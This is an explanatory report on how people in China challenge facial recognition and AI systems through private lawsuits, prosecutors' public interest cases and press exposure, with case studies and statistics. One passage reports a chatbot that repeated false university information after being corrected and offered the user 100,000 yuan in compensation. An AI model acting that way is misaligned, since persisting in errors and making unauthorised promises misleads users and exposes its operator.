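Gu got all of this back, so he broke even. If he had lost the appeal, he would have been about 6,275 yuan out of pocket. A resident in his position who hires a lawyer can at best break even, so suing makes no financial sense however strong the case is. Even with a 90% chance of winning, the expected loss is about 630 yuan, before counting any time spent. Repayment is also uncertain, because under the 2021 Provisions a court "may" include reasonable lawyer's fees in the award but is not required to.

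A resident could save most of the money by suing without a lawyer, but would then have to know which law to cite. Gu's case depended partly on whether it concerned privacy or personal information, a distinction few people would think to make. Guo, who teaches law, told Sixth Tone that ordinary people may not even know how to file a suit.

Suing also takes time. Guo waited more than 17 months from filing to the appeal judgment, and then pursued the retrial. Gu's appeal alone took just over three months. Guo could treat the effort as part of his job, since he studies personal information protection and valued the practical experience. Most people with an annual zoo pass would find it easier to give in or go elsewhere.

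Losing one of these lawsuits costs a company very little. Guo's award was smaller than the price of his pass. Lao predicted that businesses would conclude that few customers sue, and that the occasional one who wins gets their data deleted and a small payment. The Tianjin manager paid more, but nearly all of it went to Gu's legal bill. Regulators can impose larger penalties. Biometric Update's *Chinese firms fined for facial recognition overuse, more city govts mull restrictions* puts the fine on the three Ningbo property developers at 250,000 yuan, about 240 times what Guo received.

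In the United States, a class action can change this calculation, because one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint. In June 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let iPhone users sue Apple as three classes over face data that the Photos app allegedly collected without consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple iPhone Users Win Class Certification for Biometric Suit* (2026). The judge has not decided whether Apple broke the law. Guo said that the Chinese system does not allow class actions of this kind, so he thought prosecutors were better placed to bring such cases.

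### How many people sue, and how many win

Few people seem to sue over privacy in China. Courts there resolved 1,678 privacy-related cases from 2016 to 2020, about 336 a year, according to China Daily's *New rules to curb misuse of facial recognition tech*. In 2025, they handled 37.5 million cases of all kinds, including the enforcement of earlier judgments, according to the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report.

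The figure of 1,678 probably leaves out disputes like Guo's, which the court recorded as a service contract dispute. Gu's case could have fallen into either of two categories, depending on whether the clerk followed the trial court or the appeal court. Anyone counting these lawsuits has to search under several labels, and older counts of "privacy" cases are likely too low.

Criminal cases are much more common. Chinese courts heard 10,059 prosecutions for infringing personal information between June 2017 and June 2021, roughly 2,500 a year. More than 21,000 people received prison terms, 3,803 of them for three years or more. The two sets of figures cover different periods and kinds of wrongdoing, but the state appears to punish data thieves far more often than individuals take companies to court.

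Lawsuits over data may have become more frequent since then. In August 2025 the Supreme People's Court reported a noticeable increase in data-related cases, according to China Daily's *Top court releases landmark data-related cases to guide adjudication* (2025). Those cases also include disputes over who owns or may use data, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from people objecting to the use of their own information.

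None of these official figures shows how often people who sue companies over personal information win. Estimating that would require a representative sample of judgments, including cases the plaintiffs lost, which has become harder to assemble.

### Why the known cases are not typical

Chinese courts have published far fewer judgments online since about 2021, the year the Supreme People's Court's Provisions on face recognition and the PIPL took effect. If researchers find few lawsuits under the new rules, they can't easily tell whether few people sued or the courts published few of the judgments. Disputes that the parties settle privately may leave no judgment.

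Gu's defeat in the district court is easy to trace because the appeal judges described it when they reversed the ruling. A similar loss by a resident who did not appeal would be much harder to find.

Officials choose the model cases to instruct people. When the Supreme People's Court published its second batch of property disputes in December 2026, Xinhua reported that the cases were meant to guide managers to meet their obligations and owners to defend their rights "rationally". An office of Beijing's Party committee compiled *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of technology cases. The office chose 46 cases, after expert review, from submissions by courts, prosecutors, regulators and lawyers' associations. This is a reasonable way to pick instructive examples, but the chosen cases reveal little about how an ordinary lawsuit ends.

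The volume of model cases can also be misleading. The Supreme People's Court issued or helped issue close to two dozen groups of them in November and December 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor. A subject may appear often in these groups because the leadership cares about it, even if few such disputes reach judges.

In 2025 the court released a set of facial recognition cases, and those described by Biometric Update are all prosecutions of individuals. A man surnamed Xu bought about 130 people's facial images online and used software to get past face checks on gaming accounts. He was sentenced to nine months in prison. Another man resold facial images and videos, and a third broke into 193 home surveillance cameras. Someone who read only these summaries would conclude that petty criminals are the main threat to people's facial data, because the summaries don't mention the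 property managers and parks that collect thousands of facial images.

Jia argues that this is partly intentional. In his account, courts, prosecutors and police circulate model cases to present the state as the guardian of people's privacy. The offenders in these cases may be criminals, greedy companies or careless local governments, but never the central party-state. His argument would also explain why Li's case suited the People's Court Case Database, because the defendant was a property company and the remedy was cheap.

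### What the lawsuits changed

All three plaintiffs won something for themselves. The wider effects are smaller and harder to attribute to the courts.

| Outcome | Guo and the safari park | Gu and the Tianjin manager | Li and the Chongqing manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy for one person | 1,038 yuan; deletion of face data and fingerprints | Deletion; another way in; 6,200 yuan in lawyer's fees | Deletion; another way in |
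| Changed practice for all users | The park announced a choice after he sued, but applied it unevenly | None ordered | None ordered |
| General rule for a sector | None from the courts; some influence on a draft local rule | None; the court applied an existing rule | None, but other judges can now follow the case |
| Limit on a state agency's own use | None | None | None |
| Withdrawal of a system | None | None; the court found the gate lawful | None |

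In 2019, a year before any court ruled, the safari park announced that visitors could choose how to enter, but the change may not have lasted. The appeal court found that the park had stopped using fingerprint entry, which is hard to reconcile with that announcement. In April 2021, an employee told a Sixth Tone reporter posing as a customer that annual pass holders had to use face recognition, then agreed to register the reporter without it. Guo called the park's offer of a choice empty. Visitors could apparently avoid the scan if they knew to ask, but the judgment did not require the park to tell them.

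Guo probably had more influence on legislation than on the park. VICE's *Facial recognition is running amok in China. The people are pushing back* cites an interviewee surnamed Ma, who considered Guo instrumental in promoting Hangzhou's draft rule against compulsory biometric checks in housing compounds. Guo also sent proposals on biometric data to the drafters of the PIPL.

Guo's effect on the Supreme People's Court is less certain. The 2021 Provisions came out less than four months after his appeal, and their rules on forced consent settle much of the question that the Hangzhou judges had avoided. Lao writes that the Hangzhou judgments clearly conflict with the new rules on several points, including what counts as informed consent. But when the Supreme People's Court explained why it had acted, it pointed to shops that a television programme had exposed. Guo's lawsuit may have helped draw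 attention to the subject, but crediting him with the rules would overstate his role.

Courts can also issue a "judicial suggestion", a non-binding letter recommending that a regulator or company fix a problem the judges noticed during a case. Such a letter could prompt a regulator to inspect every gate in a district, which a judgment in favour of one resident cannot do. Neither the Tianjin judgment nor Lao's article on Guo's case mentions a judicial suggestion.

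Lao achieved a broader change at her compound without suing. After she objected, the management let all homeowners choose between access cards, phones and face recognition, according to VICE. Neither Gu nor Li had asked a court to order a change for everyone.

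## Lawsuits over algorithms and generative AI

Gu and Li could point to the gate they objected to, but a customer who suspects an app of overcharging sees only their own price, while the company holds the records of what everyone else paid. A plaintiff's chances in a lawsuit over an algorithm therefore depend heavily on when the judge asks the company to explain itself.

### Who has to prove what

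In an ordinary Chinese tort case (a claim for a wrong outside a contract), the plaintiff has to show a wrongful act, harm caused by that act, and fault. Fault is the hardest of these to prove when software is involved, because a model can produce something harmful without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. A judge can order a company to hand over a document it controls, but only if the plaintiff knows the document exists. If the company refuses, the judge may accept the plaintiff's version of what the document says.

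Some kinds of dispute put more of the work on the company.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data | That the company infringed their rights and caused harm | That it was not at fault |
| Defamation by a chatbot | The false statement, the harm and the company's fault, for example that it ignored a complaint | Nothing at first, though it will want to describe its safeguards |
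| Copying by an AI model | That the model produced the content, and that it closely resembles the original | Where the training data came from and how the model works, if the developer denies infringement |
| Dismissal | That the employer dismissed them | That it had lawful grounds |

Someone with a choice of claims will therefore usually do better to sue over personal data than over reputation.

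### An overpriced hotel room

In July 2020 a customer surnamed Hu paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel room through Ctrip, a large Chinese online travel agency. She was a "diamond" member, which was supposed to earn her discounts. At checkout she learned that the hotel's own price was 1,377.63 yuan. Ctrip refunded only part of the difference, so she sued in a district court in the city of Shaoxing and accused the company of using her data to charge her more.

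Hu won her case against Ctrip in July 2021. Ctrip had promised its members better prices and then shown her one that was more than double the real price, which the judges treated as fraud. The press treated the case as a victory over algorithmic price discrimination, a broader reading than the court's reasoning supported. Chinese consumer law triples the damages for fraud, so Hu received three times the 1,511.37 yuan overcharge, plus the 243.37 yuan that Ctrip had not yet refunded, a total of 4,777.48 yuan.

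The court also ordered Ctrip either to let Hu use the app without accepting its existing service agreement and privacy policy, or to revise the terms on unnecessary data collection for her. Like the orders in the facial recognition cases, this one covered only the plaintiff. It may not have survived Ctrip's appeal, so the money she was awarded is the more certain result of her suit.

Hu had the hotel's bill, so she did not have to show how Ctrip's software set prices. Most customers have no such evidence. A man in Changsha sued the delivery company Meituan after finding that he had paid 4.1 yuan for delivery while another customer paid 3.1 yuan for the same order, placed minutes apart at the same shop. The court accepted that delivery fees change with demand, and he lost. Companies can usually offer a similar explanation, such as a voucher for new customers, which outsiders cannot easily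 test.

In its 2026 opinions on AI disputes, the Supreme People's Court told judges to hold a business liable if it uses an algorithm to set unreasonably different terms for the same product and causes harm. This should settle whether such pricing can be a civil wrong. The opinions do not give customers access to the prices other people paid, so the man in Changsha would probably still lose.

### When a platform accuses a user

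A user of an online platform had more success challenging an automated decision. The Beijing Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, published the case as one of eight in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025). The platform's software classified a short text the user had posted as unlabelled AI-generated content, and the platform hid the post and suspended the account for a day. The user insisted that a person had written it.

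The court accepted that the platform could screen posts, but held that the platform had to give a reasonable explanation for this decision because it controlled the tool and acted on the result. The user could hardly produce drafts of a few lines typed on the spot. The platform offered its algorithm's registration details, which did not show how the software had assessed this post. The court ordered the platform to withdraw the penalty and delete the record.

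Unlike Meituan in the pricing cases, the platform had accused its customer of breaking a rule, so it had an accusation to justify. Users can make the same argument against account bans, withheld payments and rejected posts, which makes these easier to challenge than prices or search rankings. The ruling does not bind other courts, though, and according to National Law Review, the Beijing court's examples may have limited authority unless the Supreme People's Court has also adopted them.

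### Cloned voices and faces

Courts have been most willing to help people whose voice or face someone has copied. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor surnamed Yin, whose voice had been cloned and sold in a text-to-speech app. A media company had hired Yin to record audiobooks and passed the recordings to a software company, which used them to build the product. The defendants argued that they had the rights to the recordings, but the court held that copyright in a recording does not include permission to clone the speaker's voice. It awarded Yin an apology and 250,000 yuan.

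In another case in the same court, a model surnamed Liao sued over a face-swapping app that had turned videos of her into templates where paying users could insert their own faces. The court rejected her claim that the app had infringed her right to control the use of her likeness, because her face no longer appeared in the finished videos. But it ordered the company to apologize and compensate her for processing her facial data without consent to make the templates.

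Sellers who use fake celebrity adverts are harder to trace than the companies these plaintiffs sued. 李 (2026), in *伪造名人肖像、虚假带货泛滥，电商AI仿冒黑灰产狂飙*, describes a Beijing business that used an AI-generated likeness of the television presenter Li Zimeng to sell fish-oil sweets. It took more than a thousand orders in half a month. The market regulator fined it 200,000 yuan, but most buyers could not fully recover their losses. Under the 2026 opinions, courts should support punitive damages where such adverts amount to fraud. Consumer law sets these at three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan, which gives buyers of cheap goods some reason to sue if they can find the seller.

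Platforms can stop far more of these adverts than courts can. By June 2026 the shopping arm of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had acted against 12,000 impostor accounts after problems arose. It then tested a tool that checks in advance for the registered faces and names of about 180 leading influencers, and reported that this had blocked 92,000 accounts. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that Douyin could have blocked many more fakes earlier. 经济日报's *识别AI仿冒平台需担起责任* (2026), a state newspaper commentary, argued in October that platforms have no excuse, because the fakes follow a recognisable formula of a famous face, a shopping link and an exaggerated pitch.

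### When a chatbot is wrong

In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When Liang corrected it, the chatbot repeated the error and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it turned out to be wrong. When Liang pasted in details from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

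The company replied that the text came from a model and was not a promise, that it had taken reasonable care, and that Liang had lost nothing. According to 浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper, the court ruled against Liang, holding that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding declaration, either for itself or as the company's agent. The ruling on the promise seems right, since a user could otherwise coax a chatbot into offering almost anything. Liang had found the correct information before relying on the wrong information, so the case leaves open what would happen to an applicant who missed a deadline because of a chatbot's mistake.

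Another court held a provider liable after its model falsely attributed a crime to someone. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (姜佩杉, 2026), an article in the courts' own newspaper, contrasts the two rulings. Both are compatible with a fault rule, since the invented campus caused Liang no measurable loss, while an invented conviction damages a real person's reputation.

### Workers replaced by AI

A worker surnamed Zhou evaluated the accuracy of AI models' answers for a financial technology company in Hangzhou. The company told him that AI could replace him and offered him a lower position with less pay. When he refused, it fired him.

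Chinese employers may dismiss a worker if a "material change in objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. According to *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026), the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that replacing Zhou to save money was not such a change. The court said the company, which had chosen to adopt the technology, could not pass the cost on to its employees. Under Chinese labour law, an unlawfully dismissed worker can ask for the job back or for twice the normal severance pay.

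The court presented the judgment as an example for future cases. The judgment protects workers against one way of losing a job to AI, but it does not prevent an employer from automating the work, declining to renew a fixed-term contract or negotiating a payoff. Zhou did not need to know anything about the software to win, because employers have to justify a dismissal and his employer gave a poor reason.

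### How fast the caseload is growing

Judges and journalists agree that AI disputes are increasing quickly, but there is little hard data. Cao (2025), in *AI-related court cases surge in Beijing*, quotes a vice-president of the Beijing Internet Court who said that AI cases were growing rapidly. He did not say how many of the more than 245,000 lawsuits the court had concluded since 2018 involved AI.

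The closest thing to a national growth figure is for disputes over the ownership and sale of data. Chinese courts concluded 908 of these in 2025, 25.6 percent more than in the previous year, according to Cao (2026), in *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*. That implies about 720 in 2024. Many of these cases were probably between companies, and the figure would not normally include a dispute over a cloned voice. Even if there were ten times as many AI lawsuits as this, they would be a tiny share of the 37.5 million cases that courts handled in 2025.

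### The 2026 opinions

The opinions the Supreme People's Court published on 7 September 2026 contain 24 articles on personal rights, consumers, intellectual property, self-driving cars, court procedure and crime. They apply existing statutes, since China has no general AI law.

Article 3 applies ordinary fault liability to harm caused with AI unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what precautions its makers took and what was technically possible. A company that kept records of its safety work will find this test easier to pass. The PIPL's presumption of fault still applies because it is in a statute.

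**Evidence.** The rule in the table on copying by AI models comes from the opinions. Li Jian, a senior intellectual property judge, justified it by saying that outsiders cannot obtain the evidence, according to 刘言 (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*. Outsiders cannot obtain the evidence about prices either, but the rule covers only copyright. In other cases, Article 17 requires judges to guide the parties on what evidence to produce and to use technical experts where necessary. That could help a plaintiff without a lawyer, but it leaves a lot to the individual judge.

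**Platform duties.** Under Article 7, a company whose generative AI produces defamatory or private material is liable if it does not act promptly after a complaint. The complaint must include initial evidence and the complainant's real identity. This adapts the rule for websites that host other people's posts. The rule fits AI less well, because a website can delete a post, while a model may produce the same falsehood again in different words. The victim also has to discover the falsehood, which may appear only in other people's private chats.

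The court's adjudication committee, its top decision-making body on legal questions, thought companies should sometimes be liable without a complaint. It said judges could use an existing provision of the Civil Code against providers that ignore obvious infringement. The drafters left this out of the opinions but confirmed it in a separate article on how to apply them.

Article 8 of the opinions explains how courts should apply the Civil Code's injunctions to cases such as fake sexual videos, where a judgment a year later would be little use to the victim. If the victim provides evidence of the infringement and of harm that would be hard to repair, the court can order the person spreading the video to stop, and the platform and the AI company to act. This may be the most useful part of the opinions for ordinary people, if judges act within days.

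Article 6 allows companies to train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, within a reasonable scope, unless the person has clearly refused. Companies need consent if the training would significantly affect the person. But few people will know that a company is using their old posts, so few will refuse.

The opinions do not settle whether AI-generated work can have copyright or whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission. Some courts have already taken a position. The Beijing Internet Court, for example, found that a user's choice of prompts and settings for an image made with Stable Diffusion reflected enough personal judgment for copyright protection. The Supreme People's Court plans to issue reference cases and answers to judges' questions until it can agree on a rule.

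### Who shaped the opinions

The Supreme People's Court set up a drafting group in 2025, led by its Research Office, with a large contribution from its intellectual property division. The group reviewed questions from lower-court judges, earlier cases and foreign law, then consulted courts, agencies, industry and experts. The Supreme People's Court Monitor considers it normal for the court not to consult the general public on a document of this type. The Monitor infers that the agencies consulted probably included the Party's propaganda department and the CAC's parent commission.

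An AI company therefore had a way to comment on the fault rule before it took effect, while a person whose voice had been cloned did not. The effect on the text is hard to judge. The adjudication committee asked for additions that industry had no obvious reason to want, including protection for the likenesses of dead people and an article on AI-enabled crime. Its members also said that judges should restrain companies' pursuit of profit. Public concern may have reached the drafters through lawsuits and the press, but the drafters could choose which complaints to consider.

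### Protection and the "margin for error"

The leadership of China's top court describes a policy more favorable to AI companies than Yin and Zhou suggest. In his report to the legislature in March 2026, Zhang Jun said that courts had "accurately grasped the 'margin for error' in technological innovation", according to Dang (2026), in *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*. His example was a case much like Liang's, in which the developer had taken due care and the user had suffered no actual harm. The opinions also tell judges to encourage exploration and tolerate failure. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, reports that the court chose the fault rule to avoid burdening a young industry with too much liability. Another article allows judges to excuse people who release free open-source code and disclose its functions and risks.

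The two descriptions mostly concern different defendants. Yin, Liao and Zhou each had a claim against a business that had used AI at the expense of an identifiable person, and the court could compensate them without making AI models more expensive to build. Liang's claim would have exposed every chatbot company to lawsuits over routine mistakes if it had succeeded. Judges have been generous to plaintiffs where the cost to the industry is low. That generosity will be tested when someone suffers serious harm from an ordinary error by a widely used model and the company shows that it took the usual precautions. Under Article 3, the victim could well lose.

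### Uses of AI that rarely reach a court

The successful plaintiffs above either knew that an algorithm or model had affected them or did not need to know. Many people never find out. An applicant rejected by recruitment software receives the same letter as any other rejected applicant, and a shop that drops down a platform's rankings can only guess why. Delivery riders know that an algorithm sets their deadlines, but they have had more success through public outcry than through lawsuits.

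State uses of AI are almost absent from these cases. The opinions concern civil disputes and crimes, and none cites the Administrative Litigation Law as a legal basis. Yet the Blavatnik School of Government (2025) at Oxford reports that China has integrated AI across its criminal justice system. Courts also use AI, including the high court of Hainan province, where software that helps draft judgments has cut drafting time by 70 percent. The school's example of a Chinese court ruling on AI in legal proceedings concerns a lawyer's use of it, and in that case the Xiamen Maritime Court required lawyers to disclose when they had used AI.

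## Public interest cases brought by prosecutors

Unlike private plaintiffs, Chinese prosecutors can inspect a company's records and ask a court for an order that protects everyone the company affects. They also choose which abuses to pursue, and the new law on public interest litigation gives them less room to pursue government agencies over personal information.

### From a tip to a case

Anyone can send prosecutors a tip. Article 15 of the new law requires them to deal with it promptly. They don't have to tell the sender what they did, although a regulator must do so after a complaint about facial recognition. Prosecutors also come across abuses in their other work, for instance when they charge someone with selling stolen data.

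Wei (2026), in *Procuratorial Public Interest Litigation Law*, compares the October 2025 and June 2026 drafts of the law. The October draft required prosecutors to forward tips outside their remit to the right authority, and the June draft required them to notify "interested parties" when they closed a civil case. The final law contains neither duty and offers no appeal to people whose tips prosecutors ignore.

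Once they open a case, prosecutors can question people, inspect premises, copy documents and commission expert appraisals, but they cannot detain anyone or seize property. These powers would help most in cases about algorithms. The man in Changsha who sued Meituan could not see how the company had set his delivery fee, but a prosecutor could ask for the records.

Agencies don't always cooperate with prosecutors. In *检察公益诉讼迎来第一部专门法律* (孟, 2026), a *Legal Daily* article, Chengdu prosecutor Yang Qiang says some agencies used to stall by citing internal procedures or the need to ask their superiors. Under the new law, prosecutors can report an uncooperative agency to its superiors or to the state's anti-corruption body, which Yang expects to make a real difference. The October draft of the law would also have let prosecutors order an agency or company to assist, but lawmakers removed that power.

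### Pressing an agency to act

An administrative public interest case targets an agency that has broken the law or failed to supervise others. Prosecutors first discuss their findings with the agency, then send it a written notice called a procuratorial recommendation. The notice sets out the facts, the legal grounds, the changes the prosecutors want and a deadline. The agency has to make the changes and reply in writing. An agency that thinks it has done nothing wrong has 15 days to object.

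Prosecutors then have three months from the deadline to check whether the problem remains, or 30 days if the agency has denied the problem. A higher procuratorate can allow three more months in a difficult case. If the problem remains, they must sue within another 30 days. An agency with a two-month deadline could therefore do nothing for about six months, or nine in a difficult case, before prosecutors had to take it to court.

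Yang Huixin, a professor at the National Prosecutors College, told 孟 that about 98 percent of these cases end at the notice stage, before a lawsuit. Agencies may comply because they expect to lose in court, or because a lawsuit would embarrass them in front of their superiors. Prosecutors may also prefer problems that an agency is willing to fix, and they decide when a fix is good enough. The October draft of the law let them close a case once the agency had "fully" taken corrective measures, but the final law leaves out "fully".

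Chinese prosecutors do sue the government, at least over subjects the leadership wants them to police. China Daily's *Public interest litigation grows steadily, top procuratorate says* (2026) reports that prosecutors handled more than 129,000 public interest cases of all kinds in the first 11 months of 2025, about 92 percent of them against agencies. If the usual 2 percent of the cases against agencies go to court, that would mean roughly 2,400 lawsuits. Most of this work has nothing to do with AI. It began with pollution, food and drug safety, and state property, and the seven model lawsuits in the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPC, SPP release third batch of typical administrative public interest litigation cases* (2025) come from a wide range of fields.

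Prosecutors can ask for an order to perform a legal duty, or for a ruling that an official act was unlawful or void. They have to prove both the agency's wrongdoing and the harm to the public. In an ordinary administrative lawsuit the agency must prove that its act was lawful, and the October draft applied the same rule to prosecutors' cases. Under the final text the agency "may" offer evidence, so proving that it acted unlawfully could be harder for a prosecutor than for a private citizen.

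### Suing a company

Prosecutors can bring civil public interest cases against companies, other organisations or individuals. In cases about personal information, they have to show that the defendant handled data unlawfully and infringed the rights of many people. They can ask the court to stop the practice, restore the previous situation and award compensation. They have one year from opening the case to sue, with a possible three-month extension.

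Article 14 bars prosecutors from opening a civil case if they could protect the public effectively by pressing an agency to do its job. If another body is entitled to sue, such as a consumer organisation, prosecutors must also notify it or publish an announcement for 30 days, and wait to see whether it acts. Caixin's *China Drafts Debut Legislation for Public Interest Litigation* (2025) quotes Wu Jun, a law scholar at Soochow University, who argues that this fixed order delays justice and that the different bodies should be able to sue together. Thirty days is short compared with a year's investigation, but a company can scan many people's faces in that time.

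### The number of cases

Prosecutors took up personal information slowly, then very quickly, and the caseload has since shrunk.

| Period | Public interest cases over personal information |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 147 |
| 2020 | 750 |
| 2021 | 2,276 |
| 2022, first three quarters | 5,188 |
| 2023 | About 6,400 |
| 2024 | 5,061 |
| 2025, first 11 months | 4,086 |

The number of cases grew about fifteenfold between 2019 and 2021, although the PIPL was in force for only the last two months of that period. MLex's *Chinese prosecutors log 5,061 public-interest privacy cases in 2024* (2025) reports that the 2024 total was 21 percent lower than the year before, which implies about 6,400 cases in 2023. If prosecutors kept up that year's pace in December 2025, they handled about 4,460 cases in 2025, roughly 30 percent fewer than in 2023.

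Prosecutors handled about 190,000 public interest cases of all kinds in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Chinese procuratorates handle 190,000 public interest litigation cases in 2023* (2024). The pace in 2025 was about 26 percent lower, so most of the fall in personal information cases probably reflects a general cutback. Some of the decline may be healthy. Tian Zhipeng, a former senior prosecutor in Beijing, told 孟 that prosecutors had at times filed too many suits because their offices treated the number as a measure of performance.

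These totals combine notices to agencies with civil suits, and they count a case about a stolen customer list the same as one about a face scanner. They show fairly well how much attention prosecutors give to personal data, but they are a poor guide to how often prosecutors challenge AI.

### Faces and algorithms

In the clearest case about an algorithm, a short-video app run by "a Beijing company", as the official account calls it, let children open accounts without a parent's proper consent and stored their locations and their facial and voice features. Its recommendation algorithm showed their videos to users who liked watching videos of children, and those users could message the children. One man found children this way and molested three of them.

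Prosecutors in Hangzhou's Yuhang district sued the company in 2020. The company settled the following year, agreeing to stop the infringement, delete the data, apologise publicly and pay 1.5 million yuan to a child-protection charity. Prosecutors in Beijing also sent a notice to the city's CAC office, which supervised the company's changes and then checked other video platforms. This case went further than the other lawsuits over algorithms because it changed the product for every child who used it and led a regulator to look at competitors. The Supreme People's Procuratorate, the head office of the prosecution service, later made it a guiding case.

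Prosecutors in Huzhou, also in Zhejiang province, sued a tourism company that had collected visitors' facial data without valid consent, and the company deleted it. Guo Bing had hoped prosecutors would bring this kind of case against the safari park he sued.

MLex's *China's top prosecutor highlights landmark public-interest cases on data protection* (2026) describes six model cases from January 2026, covering facial recognition in housing compounds, smart parking systems, fake job adverts and doxxing (publishing someone's private details online to harass them). The Supreme People's Procuratorate has told local offices to give priority to sensitive data, including biometric data.

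Its next set of model cases, published in November 2026 to mark five years of the PIPL, is almost entirely about criminals. The eight cases in 涉网络“开盒”、“饭圈”乱象等，最高检发布案例 involve data dealers, doxxers, fake recruiters, private detectives who used GPS trackers and people who sold celebrities' travel plans. Three of the eight include a public interest claim alongside or instead of a criminal charge. In one, over stolen health records, prosecutors based the damages on the data's sensitivity, its value and the risk that it would leave the country. Prosecutors could use the same method to set damages for unlawfully collected facial data.

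### Whether prosecutors replace class actions

Few people sue on their own when a company misuses the data of thousands. In a Japanese law journal article on China's system, 袁 (2024) cites two leaks in Japan. One exposed the details of about 50,000 people, of whom 14 sued. The other affected about 4.5 million people, of whom 5 sued. China has no American-style class action for these disputes, and public interest suits are supposed to fill the gap.

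Prosecutors' public interest cases partly fill the gap left by private lawsuits. One suit can cover every user at no cost to them, and prosecutors have investigative powers that private lawyers lack. An order to delete a whole database is also worth more to most people than a small payment.

But the victims don't get the money. In the short-video case it went to a charity, so a family that wanted compensation would still have had to sue separately. Victims also can't start the case, join it or object to the settlement the way members of a class action can. The new law requires a court to publish a settlement for at least 30 days and to check that it does not harm other people's rights. Publication gives outsiders a chance to complain but no right to a hearing.

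Who chooses the targets matters even more. American class action lawyers work for a share of the money, so they look for rich defendants and provable losses, and may ignore other cases. Chinese prosecutors follow the party-state's priorities. Both systems miss cases, but a Chinese resident whose complaint is not a priority cannot take it to another prosecutor who would profit from pursuing it.

Independent groups could make up for this, as they have in environmental law. Environmental organisations have brought public interest suits since a 2014 amendment, sometimes against projects that officials had failed to stop. *China's New Environmental Governance Framework and the Future of Public Interest Litigation*, from USALI, a research institute on Asian law at New York University, finds that China's new environmental code significantly constrains these suits. Privacy groups have always had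 less freedom, because under the PIPL the CAC must designate them before they can bring public interest suits.

### When the government is at fault

Cases about the government's own handling of personal data tend to concern carelessness. In Le'an, a county in Jiangxi province, government offices had published official information online without removing residents' personal details, such as identity numbers. The offices took the details down after prosecutors pressed them to do so. This reduced the risk of fraud, but no one questioned the offices' right to hold the data.

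Prosecutors send notices to other agencies for supervising a company too loosely, as they did to the Beijing CAC office after the short-video case. In these cases they are asking the state to do more, and the company bears most of the burden. Prosecutors would be asking the state to do less if they brought a case against a police force for running unnecessary face searches. The model cases on personal information include no such case, although there could be unpublished exceptions.

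Prosecutors can also deal with a public body without suing it or naming it. In the first of the November 2026 cases, 11 people ran a business that resold household registration records, financial details and location histories for about 1.98 million yuan. They bought much of this data from overseas collections of leaked records. Household registration records come from the police, so some of the data probably came from the state originally. Prosecutors alerted the organisations that had held the leaked data, met them and pushed for inspections, which led to action against insiders. The sellers went to prison for eight months to three and a half years. The published account does not name the organisations.

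From January 2027 even the threat of a suit will be weaker. The October 2025 draft had a single list of fields for all public interest cases, which included personal information and a general clause for "other fields" that the law might specify. The June 2026 draft split the list in two, kept personal information only for civil suits and dropped the general clause, and the final law does the same. In their explanation of the changes, lawmakers cited Party policy, the constitutional role of prosecutors and a preference for fields that were already fairly mature in practice, but did not mention personal information.

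Immaturity is a weak reason, since prosecutors had handled more than 20,000 personal information cases by then. The committee treated antitrust the same way, so it may simply have wanted a tidier list. An agency may also have objected, though nobody has said so. A prosecutor who wants to act against an agency over personal data will now have to use another heading. A leak of schoolchildren's records could come under the protection of minors, and a leak that helps phone scammers could come under telecom fraud. Neither heading would cover an adult who thinks a public body has no good reason to keep a scan of their face. Prosecutors could still send that body a recommendation, but if it refused, they would have no clear power to sue.

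## Press exposure and public outcry

People who get no help from prosecutors or courts can still complain in public. Public complaints don't require a plaintiff or a statute, and companies can respond to them within hours. They have changed more commercial AI in China than lawsuits have. But officials decide how widely a complaint spreads, and they tolerate complaints about companies much more than complaints about the state.

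### From a scandal to a rule

Sesame Credit, a service from Ant, the Alibaba affiliate behind the payment app Alipay, scores people using data about their spending and behaviour. The score can, for example, spare them the deposit on a rented bicycle. In January 2018 Alipay sent its users a summary of their year's spending. A lawyer, Yue Shenshan, noticed small print on the opening screen with a box already ticked, which signed users up to Sesame Credit and let it share their data. His post about it spread quickly. Sesame Credit apologised the same day and called the setting extremely stupid, and the CAC summoned its managers within days. A year later four government bodies began a campaign against apps that collect data unlawfully. At the end of 2019, Hong Kong Free Press reported, the government issued a list of unlawful app practices that includes obtaining consent through a pre-ticked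 box.

Zao, an app released at the end of August 2019, used a single photograph to put a user's face on a film star's body. It topped the download charts within days. Users then noticed that the terms gave the company a permanent, irrevocable and transferable right to the images they uploaded. The company rewrote the terms, and the industry ministry summoned Momo, the dating-app business linked to the company. In November regulators issued rules requiring labels on video and audio faked with deep learning. The 2021 judicial interpretation let courts strike out terms like Zao's.

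On 15 March 2021, World Consumer Rights Day, state television broadcast its yearly exposé of businesses. Its reporters found that shops selling Kohler bathrooms, BMW cars and Max Mara clothes used cameras to recognise returning visitors' faces without telling them. Kohler said it had disconnected its cameras overnight. When the Supreme People's Court published its Provisions that July, Caixin quoted a senior judge who complained of "famous stores" that analysed customers' gender, age and mood. The practice continued after the broadcast, and the Chongqing estate company that the CAC punished in 2026 was also using cameras to identify customers for marketing.

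| Scandal | Company's first response | Official action | Wider rule or campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame Credit, January 2018 | Apology the same day | Summons within days | Campaign against apps, January 2019 |
| Zao, August 2019 | New terms within days | Summons within a week | Labels for faked video, November 2019 |
| Delivery deadlines, September 2020 | Extra minutes the next day | Public warning from the CAC two months later | Guidance, July 2021; algorithm rules, March 2022 |
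| Shop cameras, March 2021 | Cameras disconnected overnight | Fines for three property developers in Ningbo | Judicial interpretation, July 2021 |

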